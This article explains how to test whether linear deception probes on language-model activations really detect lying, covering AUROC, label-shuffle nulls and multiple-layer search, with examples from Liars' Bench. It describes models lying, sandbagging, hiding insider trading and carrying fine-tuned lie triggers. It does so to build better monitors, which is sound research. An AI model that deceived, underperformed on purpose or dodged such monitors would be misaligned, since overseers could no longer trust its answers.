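# Null distributions and held-out tests for deception probes

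## What does a claim that a probe detects deception assert?

A deception probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations during a response and scores how likely the response is to be deceptive. Researchers want one because a lie may look no different from an honest answer. For example, a model that denies knowing something writes the same sentence whether or not it knows, so a monitor that sees only the transcript may be unable to tell which denials are lies. If the model's internal computation differs when it lies, a probe could detect the difference with little extra computation, since it needs only one dot product per response and no second run of the model.

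Deception probes often score very well, but a probe can get a good score without detecting deception. The researchers may have tried so many probes that one was bound to do well by chance. Almost any direction in the model's activations might have separated the test examples. The lies might use different words from the honest answers, or the dataset might have some quirk that other datasets lack.

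### How a probe reads a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called an activation. Deception probes usually use the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, so a 50-token reply produces 4,000 vectors. A probe typically uses the vectors from one layer, averaged over the reply's tokens, which leaves one vector of 8,192 numbers per reply.

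A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The score is s = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. The weights are usually found by logistic regression, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) writes as P(deceptive | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts w and b to make the probabilities high for examples labelled deceptive and low for examples labelled honest. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it, so a claim about a linear probe is always a claim about one direction.

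Fitting a probe requires labelled examples. Most methods get them from contrast pairs, which present the same question or statement once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive. Because the question or statement is identical in both, the probe cannot use its wording to tell them apart.

The best-known recipe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2025). The account below relies on the description in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) and on a replication in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute.

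1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Insert it as the model's reply twice. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other follows the same instruction with "a deceptive person" in it. The model does not choose the words of the reply; the researchers supply them.
3. Cut the end off the statement, so that it breaks off at "The blue whale is the".
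4. Record the residual stream at one layer and fit a logistic regression that predicts which of the two instructions came first.
5. To score a new response, apply the probe to each token of the reply and average.
6. To turn scores into alarms, choose a threshold that only 1% of the model's answers to Alpaca exceed. Alpaca is a set of ordinary instructions that give no occasion to lie.

The two accounts differ on a detail of step 4. Natarajan and colleagues use every token that remains after the cut, while Cooney and colleagues describe training on only the last five.

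This training data contains no lies, because each statement breaks off before the last words, which would make it true or false. The probe learns to distinguish one instruction from the other. The hope is that the difference it finds is an intention to deceive, which will also be present when a model lies in a quite different situation. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes do capture intent rather than content, because across 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. But the same pattern would appear if the probes captured some other difference between the two instructions, such as playing an unsavoury character, and only tests on other data can distinguish these explanations.

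### Ranking responses and flagging them

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one, with a tie counting as half. If a probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine ways to pair a lie with an honest answer. The lie at 0.9 outscores all three honest answers, and the other two lies outscore two each, so the lie scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs and the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 is an inversion, meaning that honest examples tend to score above deceptive ones. Swapping the two sets of labels in this example would produce an inversion, with an AUROC of 2/9.

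AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to all six leaves it unchanged. This makes it useful for comparing probes, but an operator also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, which determines the recall and the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 0.5, the toy probe flags two of the three lies, a recall of 67%, and one of the three honest answers, a false-positive rate of 33%. At 0.8, it flags one lie and no honest answers. Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate in advance, often at 1%, and report the recall at that rate.

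The 2025 probe looked strong by both measures. Natarajan and colleagues put its AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Cooney and colleagues cite a reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate, but when they rebuilt the method, they could reach that recall only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by its average over tokens, so the threshold should come from the averages of the Alpaca answers. The code instead took the 99th percentile over individual tokens, pooled across all of those answers. With the calibration corrected, recall on a test set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. Recall falls only when the threshold rises, so the original threshold must have been too low and would have flagged more than the intended 1% of the calibration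 answers. The error does not affect the AUROC, because moving a threshold does not reorder the scores. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could shift recall a great deal.

They had also seen the probe flag completely honest responses. Later work by Parrack and colleagues, summarised by Natarajan and colleagues, found that such probes often flag fiction and innocent role-play. Natarajan and colleagues saw the same with the original instruction pair on Gemma 2 9B. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company and truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX, but the probe scores the answer as deceptive. This example comes from a part of the MASK benchmark where a role or pressure gives the model a reason to lie about facts it knows. The probe's AUROC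 there was 0.374, which means it tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than lies. Natarajan and colleagues hypothesise that the probe responds to departures from what the role calls for, so it scores the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

Detecting deception may not require activations at all, since a second language model can read the transcript and judge whether the first one lied. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite earlier work in which probes only weakly outperformed detectors without access to the model's internals. Cooney and colleagues compared the two approaches on Varied Deception, a set of trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt and then answers again under instructions to lie or to be honest. Their judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the reply and any written reasoning, but not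 the instruction. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which write no separate reasoning before they answer, the judge scored 0.52 to 0.60 and the probe scored 0.74 to 0.84. The judge outperformed the probe on every other model in their table. Most of those models do reason in writing, and apparently that reasoning often reveals the lie.

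### What counts as a lie

A test of a probe is only as good as its labels, which depend on how lying is defined. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, use the common definition that a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. They take its belief to be whatever it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. This separates lying from hallucination, in which a model says something false without knowing that it is false. Cooney and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the model must know that it is lying in the context where it lies. Holding the contrary belief in some other context is not enough. If developers fine-tune a model to claim that the sky is green, the model may come to believe the claim or may produce the words as a reflex, and in neither case does it lie under this definition.

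Most of the safety worry, though, concerns strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". Lying and strategic deception only partly overlap. A true statement chosen to mislead fits the definition of strategic deception but is not a lie, and a model that speaks a villain's lines in a story may state falsehoods without trying to fool anyone. Smith and colleagues borrow a comparison from the study of animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads its predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make the opponent think. They suspect that much of the available test data is closer to the opossum's behavior. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named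 Alice is probably not trying to influence what Alice believes.

Some datasets use an even cruder label, marking a response as deceptive whenever the model was told to deceive. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, checked one such dataset and found that in 29 to 41% of it, depending on model size, the model did not lie when told to. One model, given a deceptive prompt and asked which mammal builds a lodge for the winter, praised the elaborate lodges of the North American beaver, which is the right answer. A probe that matched the instructions perfectly would flag that reply as deceptive, which would be wrong if the label is supposed to mean a lie.

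### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe by much the same recipe on 550 contrast-pair examples, 275 honest and 275 deceptive. On Llama, each example is a vector of 8,192 numbers. Suppose one wants weights that give exactly +1 to every deceptive example and −1 to every honest one. Each example contributes one equation,

w·hᵢ = yᵢ, with yᵢ = +1 or −1,

so there are 550 equations in 8,192 unknowns. As long as the 550 activation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution, and 7,642 dimensions of freedom are left over for choosing among the solutions. The right-hand sides play no part in this argument. Toss a coin for every example, write down heads as "deceptive" and tails as "honest", and a direction still exists that classifies all 550 correctly.

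Similarly, if three points on a sheet of paper do not lie on one line, a straight line can always separate the red points from the blue ones, however they are coloured. There is far more freedom to separate 550 points in 8,192 dimensions, because there are far fewer points than dimensions. Treating five tokens of every statement as separate examples would raise the count to 2,750, still well below the number of dimensions.

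No probe can classify every training example correctly if two identical activations carry opposite labels. Most recipes also penalise large weights, which may prevent a perfect fit. But a penalty only changes which solution the procedure selects, and nothing ensures that this solution has to do with deception. Al Zami and colleagues cite earlier machine learning work for the point that many directions fit a training set when it has fewer examples than dimensions. We should therefore expect perfect accuracy on the training examples whether or not the model represents deception.

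The score therefore has to come from held-out data, examples that played no part in fitting, choosing or tuning the probe. If coin tosses decided the labels of both the training and held-out examples, the probe that was perfect in training would have an expected AUROC of 0.5 on the held-out ones. It is harder to decide how different the held-out data should be from the training data. Natarajan and colleagues fitted probes to 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested them on the held-out 20%, which gave AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The probe with the original instruction pair, for which all ten datasets were held out, averaged 0.689.

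A held-out score also needs to be compared with a null distribution, which is the spread of scores that the same procedure gives when the claimed property is absent by construction. In the earlier toy example, there are 20 ways to label three of the six responses as lies, and four of them give an AUROC of 7/9 or more. An AUROC of 0.78 on six responses is therefore unremarkable, since random labels do as well one time in five. Shuffling labels breaks any link between label and score, so it tests for luck in which responses happen to carry which label. It does not test whether the link comes from deception or from something else that differs between the two groups. Other null distributions remove other things. For instance, keeping the true labels but replacing the trained direction with random ones shows what the training contributed.

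### Liars' Bench and its hardest dataset

Much of the recent evidence on probes comes from Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks released in 2025. Al Zami and colleagues describe it as 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, from four open-weight models: Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-it. Unlike the blue whale statements, all the responses are on-policy, meaning the models wrote them. The datasets differ in what the lies are about (the world, the model itself or something in its context) and in whether the prompt explicitly pushes the model to lie or the situation alone leads it to. The counts below are for Llama and leave out the last two datasets, which use model organisms (copies of a model that the researchers fine-tuned to lie).

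| Dataset | What the lie consists of | Llama's responses | Of these, lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Told to convince the user of something about itself, the model contradicts its own belief | 267 | 167 |
| Instructed Deception | Encouraged to lie, the model misstates a fact about the world | 5,432 | 3,045 |
| Insider Trading | The model conceals insider trading | 1,080 | 423 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | In a harmful context, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question it otherwise gets right | 2,134 | 134 |
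| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report (HP-KR) | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question it has shown it can answer | 2,139 | 139 |
| Gender Secret | A fine-tuned model knows the user's gender and denies knowing it | – | – |
| Soft Trigger | A fine-tuned model answers falsely when a trigger appears in the prompt | – | – |

Liars' Bench has all five datasets without fine-tuning for Llama, four for Mistral, and three each for Qwen and Gemma, so the models' averages over the benchmark don't all cover the same datasets. Some labels may also be wrong. The harm-pressure questions come from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of WMDP may have faulty answers. When they had another model check Llama's Harm-Pressure Choice responses, it disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the responses labeled as lies and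 13% of those labeled honest. The checking model also makes mistakes, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the label noise affects published results.

HP-KR helps distinguish the possible meanings of a good score. The model is given a four-option question on a hazardous topic, followed by the request "Tell me whether you know the answer to the question, and nothing else". If it has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer but now denies it, the benchmark counts the reply as a lie. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials, but so are 135 of the 2,000 honest replies, because Llama cannot answer some of the questions. In 78 lies and 112 honest replies, the full text is "I do not know the answer." A judge that reads only that sentence cannot tell the lies from the honest replies. Al Zami and colleagues report that Kretschmar and colleagues found their transcript-reading judge to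 be the strongest detector overall but unable to detect the lies in HP-KR.

### One score, several claims

Al Zami and colleagues fitted a probe that reads layer 40 of Llama to 550 examples. It reaches an AUROC of 0.936 on HP-KR, with no HP-KR data in its training set. Someone might well report this as "the probe detects deception", which could mean any of six claims that need different evidence.

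At minimum, a claim that a probe detects deception means that its score beats chance. With 139 lies and 2,000 honest replies, assigning the labels at random would not produce a score of 0.936. But a study that tries many layers and settings could still find a high-scoring probe by chance. The choice of layer matters here, since the same method scores 0.109 at layer 20.

A reader would probably also take the claim to mean that training found something particular, so the probe beats arbitrary directions. Al Zami and colleagues drew 1,000 random directions and scored the same replies with each. The central 95% of the resulting AUROCs extended up to 0.926, and the trained probe's AUROC was 0.01 higher.

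For anyone who already runs a text monitor, the interesting claim is that the probe adds something to the text. On HP-KR, sorting the replies by whether they deny knowledge, without using the activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. Denials make up 125/139 = 89.9% of the lies and 135/2,000 = 6.75% of the honest replies, and for a yes-or-no score the AUROC is (1 + 0.899 − 0.0675)/2. Probes look better in other settings. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with a monitor model, Kimi K3, at the same 1% false-positive rate, on agents whose behaviour turns bad partway through a task. On the agent with the largest gap, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after that turn than the monitor did. Comparing a probe with a reader of the text at a matched error rate gives direct evidence about what the probe adds.

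The claim that a probe detects deception can also mean that the probe works on kinds of deception it was not trained on, which researchers call transfer. A probe trained on contrast pairs transfers to HP-KR, but this one success is weak evidence that it will transfer to another dataset, and the same probe scores 0.338 on Insider Trading.

It is harder to establish that the probe tracks deception and not a correlate of it. Transfer to other datasets is some evidence, but the same correlate can be present in those datasets too. Comparing lies and honest replies with identical wording is also evidence, but it doesn't rule out every correlate. Among the HP-KR replies with identical text, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so a probe could separate them by the question's topic or difficulty alone.

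Finally, the claim may be that the probe works at a usable threshold. At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of Alpaca answers, the probe with the AUROC of 0.936 flags none of the 139 lies in HP-KR. Its AUROC is high because the lies mostly score higher than the honest replies in HP-KR, but the threshold comes from a different population of responses, and every lie scores below it. Whether 1% is an acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how rare lies are in actual use.

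Some of these claims can be true even if earlier ones are false. A probe that responds to a correlate of deception may still be useful as an alarm if the correlate reliably comes with behaviour worth catching. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes along these lines. Under what they call the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, moderate signal is enough, and it matters little whether the detector picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident statements about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. A developer who uses such a statement in a safety argument needs the probe to track the belief itself, in a model whose lies nobody has labelled.

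## Could the score have arisen by chance, given how many probes were tried?

A probe that has learned nothing about deception will still score well on some test sets by chance, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads eight times out of ten. The label-shuffle test measures how often this happens. Researchers randomly reassign the honest and deceptive labels, rerun the analysis, and repeat this many times, counting how often the shuffled labels produce a score at least as high as the real ones. Golland and Fischl used the test in 2003, long before deception probes, on classifiers that sort medical scans into two groups. In *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, Ojala and Garriga (2010) describe it as a check on whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data.

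The basic test is simple, but it gets harder when the test examples are related to one another or when the reported probe is the best of many that were tried.

### The test step by step

The procedure starts with a probe fitted on training rows and scored on held-out rows. Each row is one response with its activation and label.

1. Compute the probe's AUROC on the held-out rows with the true labels.
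2. Shuffle the labels among the training rows, and separately among the held-out rows, so that each set keeps its number of lies.
3. Fit a new probe to the shuffled training labels and compute its AUROC against the shuffled held-out labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, which gives B null scores.
5. Count the null scores that are at least as high as the score from step 1. If there are b of them, p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

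If four of 999 null scores reach the real score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none does, p is 0.001, the smallest value that 999 shuffles can give. With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains the added 1. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the true labelling is equivalent to another random one. The real score is then equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the p-value the formula gives. The more obvious formula, b/B, gives zero in that case. With 20 shuffles, b/B is 0.05 or less in 2 of every 21 cases where there is nothing to find, so the false-alarm rate is 9.5% instead of the intended 5%. The problem grows with the number of tests. In the paper's example, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 shuffles each, and about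 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none of them mattered. No correction for multiple testing can remove these, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) reports that Pesarin and Salmaso object to the added 1 because, if the effect is real, the observed score does not come from the null distribution and should not be counted as part of it. That is true, but a p-value only has to be accurate when there is no effect, because it is used to limit false alarms. When the probe does work, the added 1 makes p slightly too large, and running more shuffles reduces this error.

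The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of models that screen content, uses 200 shuffles, so its smallest possible p is 1/201, or about 0.005. The paper advises reading a reported 0.005 as meaning that no shuffle reached the real score, not as an estimate of the probability. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests whether lying and sycophancy rely on the same attention heads, components that move information between tokens. It reports p < 0.0001 for all eight models, using 10,000 shuffles. The matching values reflect the number of shuffles and do not mean that the effect is equally strong in every model.

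### Refitting the probe or keeping it fixed

A faster version of the test keeps the probe fixed and shuffles only the test labels. Each shuffle takes almost no computation, because the scores stay the same and only the AUROC has to be recomputed. This version suits a probe trained on other data, such as a contrast-pair probe applied to HP-KR. It tests whether this particular probe's scores are related to the labels of this test set.

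Refitting also accounts for the luck involved in fitting. It is needed when the claim is about a method, for example that logistic regression at layer 40 can find deception, or when the score comes from cross-validation, which uses every row in turn for training and testing. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) measured how much the fitting matters for probes that look for benchmark contamination, meaning test questions in a model's training data. On simulated data with no contamination, resampling the test items around a fixed probe gave false alarms in up to 8.7% of runs, above the intended 5%. Shuffling the labels and refitting gave 2.0 to 2.5%. These figures show that a method's uncertainty is larger than that of any one probe it produces. They don't show that shuffling test labels without refitting is invalid for a fixed probe, because resampling items is a different procedure.

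The amount of compute needed for refitting depends on the type of probe. A thousand shuffles over 80 layers means 80,000 logistic regressions. Braun instead uses ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Its predictions are a matrix multiplied by the list of labels. Because the matrix depends only on the activations, it can be computed once, and each shuffle then needs only a single multiplication. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 2,000 items and 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop.

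Some studies shuffle the training labels but score the new probe against the true test labels, so the test set still contains the real difference between lies and honest answers. A probe fitted to random labels points in a roughly arbitrary direction. If lies and honest answers differ along many directions, an arbitrary direction will often separate them, either correctly or with the two groups reversed. The null scores can then spread far above and below 0.5, and the comparison is more like one with random directions than a test of whether the original score arose by chance.

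### How far luck can move an AUROC

For a fixed probe there is a formula for the spread. If the test set has n₁ lies and n₂ honest answers, the rows are independent and no two scores tie, then the AUROCs under shuffling average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)).

For 100 lies and 100 honest answers, the standard deviation is √(201/120,000), or 0.041. About 95% of shuffles fall within two standard deviations of 0.5, so for a single probe, a score of 0.65 is unusual but 0.56 is not. The table applies the formula to this example and to three real test sets. One of them, AI Liar, is a small set of fictional scenarios that Natarajan and colleagues used.

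| Test set | Lies | Honest | Standard deviation | Central 95% of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | 27 | 27 | 0.079 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| Example above | 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| HP-KR, Llama | 139 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Instructed Deception, Llama | 3,045 | 2,387 | 0.008 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

The smaller group largely determines the spread. If HP-KR had a million honest replies instead of 2,000, the standard deviation would still be above 0.024, because there would still be only 139 lies.

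Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the HP-KR results in the previous section. The AUROC of 0.936 at layer 40 is 17 standard deviations above 0.5, and the inverted score of 0.109 at layer 20 is 15 below it. However, a probe that scored 0.52 on Instructed Deception would also pass the test at the 5% level, yet it would be useless as a detector. The p-value measures how sure one can be that some link exists, not how strong the link is.

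The formula can be far too optimistic when the probe is refitted or the rows are related. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffled diagnoses between participants and refitted a probe on recordings of their brain activity. For telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, the 100 null AUROCs had a mean of 0.507 and a standard deviation of 0.114, and the real AUROC of 0.860 was higher than all of them. For telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, the probe scored 0.670 with a p-value of 0.099, which means chance alone would produce a score at least that high about one time in ten.

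### Which labels can change places

A shuffle is a fair comparison only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that if the probe detected nothing, every arrangement the shuffle can produce would have been as likely as the real one. Freely shuffling all the rows of a set of contrast pairs violates this, because each pair has one honest and one deceptive member by design, and a free shuffle labels both members of some pairs deceptive. The correct shuffle swaps the two labels within each pair with probability one half, independently of the other pairs. Neuroscientists use an equivalent procedure for repeated measurements on the same person, and *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) notes that it preserves the dependence among those measurements.

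Whether labels are shuffled freely or swapped only within pairs can decide the result. Suppose a probe's score depends heavily on the question, so that honest answers to ten questions score 1 through 10, and a deceptive instruction always adds 0.1. Each deceptive answer then outscores the honest answer to the same question and to every lower-scoring question. That is 55 of the 100 possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.55. Free shuffling gives a p of about 0.37, which would be read as no evidence that the probe detects deception. But the deceptive answer scored higher in all ten pairs. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to swap labels within pairs, only the real one gives an AUROC of 0.55, so the correct p is about 0.001. With few pairs, even a perfect result is weak evidence. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) runs a test only when there are at least eight pairs, since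 eight pairs allow 256 arrangements.

When rows share a scenario, free shuffling has the opposite problem and makes a result look too good. Suppose a dataset has ten scenarios with 200 responses each, and the model lies in every response to five of them and answers honestly in the other five. For 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.013, so an AUROC of 0.60 seems to be nearly eight standard deviations above chance. But a probe may give the 200 responses to one scenario similar scores because they share a setting, characters or prompt length. In the extreme case where every response to a scenario gets the same score, the dataset effectively contains only ten data points. The standard deviation is then about 0.19, and 0.60 is only about half a standard deviation above chance.

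All the rows from one scenario must therefore receive the same new label. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten scenarios count as deceptive, including the real one, so p cannot fall below 1/252, or about 0.004. Only adding scenarios can lower this floor. A million more responses to the same ten scenarios would not, and neither would more shuffles, because 9,999 random shuffles would reproduce the real labelling about 40 times, and each of those counts as a null score at least as high as the real one. Phipson and Smyth work through the same count for two groups of five. They add that a two-sided test, which here would also count inversions, halves the number of distinct results to 126, which raises the floor to about 0.008.

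Even a correctly grouped shuffle cannot rule out that the score comes from a correlate of deception, such as the length of the text. *Unread or Unenforced?* controls for length by exchanging labels only between prompts of similar length. Longer prompts then remain more common in one class after the shuffle, so the null scores benefit from length as much as the real score does. The same method works for any property that researchers think to measure, as long as both labels occur at each of its values. Braun treats exchangeability as a condition for running the test, so the study's protocol allows no verdict where the two sets of questions came from different periods and therefore differed in topic and vocabulary.

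### The best of many probes

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analyses tested each of the scan's many small volumes without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the story as a warning for researchers who study neural networks.

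The same thing happens with language models, although a model has fewer layers than a brain scan has volumes. If someone tries 80 worthless, independent probes, one at each layer, on the test set with 100 lies and 100 honest answers, each probe has a 2.5% chance of scoring above 0.58. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975⁸⁰, or 87%. The best of the 80 would average about 0.60, since the highest of 80 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. On AI Liar, with 27 examples of each kind, the best would average about 0.69.

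The best score expected by chance rises more and more slowly as the number of probes grows. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for M tries, the expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ measures the spread of a single score. In the example with 200 rows, the best of 160 independent worthless probes would score about 0.61, and the best of 2,000 about 0.64. So a search over layers can produce a weak positive result by chance, but it can't produce an AUROC of 0.95 unless the test set is tiny.

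The layers of a real model aren't independent. Probes at neighbouring layers read nearly the same vectors and tend to make the same mistakes, so it is difficult to say how many separate tries 80 layers amount to. If all 80 gave identical scores, picking the best would give no advantage, and a score of 0.567 would be significant at the 5% level. If they were fully independent, the best layer would need about 0.632.

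The maximum-over-layers null gives the right value without requiring an estimate of the correlation between layers. In each shuffle, one applies the same shuffled labels to every layer, computes all 80 AUROCs and records only the highest. Repeating this B times gives the distribution of the best score by chance, and the usual formula for p compares the real best score with it. Because all the layers share each shuffle, the null preserves the correlation between them. Gröger and colleagues use this method to test the similarity between pairs of neural networks, where researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers. They also correct for a bias that depends on the width of the networks. After both corrections, much of the evidence that large networks are converging on the same representations disappears, although networks still agree on which examples are close neighbours.

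This null also takes little compute when the probes are fixed, because each shuffle only requires ranking the same scores again. *Unread or Unenforced?* searches a grid of 64 combinations and takes the maximum over all 64 in each of its 200 shuffles.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows how much picking the best layer can raise a chance score in real data. Its probes predict whether a model has answered a medical question correctly. When the researchers shuffled the training labels and retrained, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, across four models and four styles of wording. Taking the best layer for each of the 16 combinations raised the average to about 0.56, with a highest value of 0.622. With the real labels, the probes scored 0.71 to 0.77, so they did detect a signal. The researchers conclude that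 the probes detect correctness and not spurious structure, but the test doesn't rule out spurious structure, because shuffling also removes the link to anything that goes along with correctness, such as how hard the question is.

Layers can also differ in the spread of their null scores. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles labels by whole game, just as one would shuffle by scenario, and finds that the null is wide at layers where the activations vary along only a few dimensions. Its measure is not an AUROC, but refitted or grouped probes could behave the same way. Most of the maxima would then come from the layers with the widest nulls, and a real but modest signal at a layer with a narrower null could fail to beat them. Dividing each layer's distance from 0.5 by that layer's null standard deviation before taking the maximum solves this.

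Besides layers, researchers also choose the tokens to average, the strength of the penalty and the wording of the instructions. If they looked at test scores while choosing, each shuffle has to repeat the choice. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reruns its selection step in every null trial. Leaving out a single step can reverse a conclusion, as it did in Braun's study, where the statistic subtracts an estimated baseline but the shuffles treated that baseline as exactly known. When Braun re-estimated the baseline from different random splits, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution. Including that variation raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

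### Other ways to allow for a search

Holm's correction starts from a separate p-value for each layer. It compares the smallest with 0.05/80, the next smallest with 0.05/79 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The layers before that point count as significant. The method is valid however the layers are correlated, but because it allows for the worst case, it misses more real effects than the maximum-over-layers null when neighbouring layers give similar results.

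Holm's correction also requires at least 1,599 shuffles, because the smallest p-value must be 0.000625 or less. With 999, no probe could pass at any layer, however good it was. For the ten-scenario dataset, the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, so Holm's correction cannot give a significant result when more than 12 layers are tested. The maximum-over-layers null produces a single p-value, which can be as low as 0.004.

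Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, combine Holm's correction with a minimum effect size. They fit 100 probes to real labels and compare their average accuracy with that of probes fitted to shuffled labels. With enough repetitions, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so they also require the real probes to be at least five percentage points better. They based this margin on results from the position just before the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence diverge. No information about grammar is available there, and the differences from the shuffled probes ranged from −2.62 to +1.65 points. Deception researchers could set a margin in the same way if they had a point in each response at which the model could not yet have started to deceive.

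Using a separate selection set avoids the need for the correction. One picks the best layer on some of the rows, then tests only that layer on rows that played no part in the choice. The search doesn't inflate the second score, so an ordinary label-shuffle test is enough. However, this leaves fewer rows for the final test, and if the selection set is small, the chosen layer may not be the best. The two sets also have to be independent, so responses to the same scenario can't be split between them.

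With pre-registration, researchers write down the layer and the analysis before they see the data, so there is no search to correct for. Psychologists adopted it after many of their published results failed to replicate. Braun's protocol fixes one weighted combination of all the layers in advance. A plan can also settle some choices and leave others open. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* describes its predictions as pre-registered and fixed before data collection. One prediction was that a probe trained on any one deception dataset would reach an AUROC of 0.90 on all the others, and it failed for all four models. But the study still reports the score of the best layer for each model, so pre-registering the predictions did not remove the search over layers.

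In that study, the search over layers can't have produced the main scores, because AUROCs of 0.998 and above are far beyond what the best of 62 layers with no signal could reach on several hundred test rows. But the search does undermine any claim about where in the model deception resides. Across resamples of the data for the largest model, the best-scoring layer ranged from layer 9 to layer 61. If dozens of layers do almost equally well, which one scores highest is mostly luck.

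All of these methods depend on an honest account of what the researchers tried. The maximum-over-layers null accounts for the 80 layers in the code, but not for the three instruction pairs abandoned in the first week. With a dated plan, readers can at least compare the account with what the researchers intended to try.

### What a search over 2,000 probes gained

The study by Natarajan and colleagues is a good test case for these methods because it reports a search both with and without a separate selection set. They scored all 2,000 probes on 150 examples, 50 from each of three deception datasets. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer explained only 2.7% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

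Two probes with the same instruction pair therefore tend to score alike even if they read different layers. The 2,000 probes amount to far fewer independent tries, and the number of instruction pairs is probably a better estimate of that number. There were 57 pairs, 23 written around particular behaviours and 34 that varied the general wording. For the same reason, a null that repeats only the search over layers would miss most of the search that mattered.

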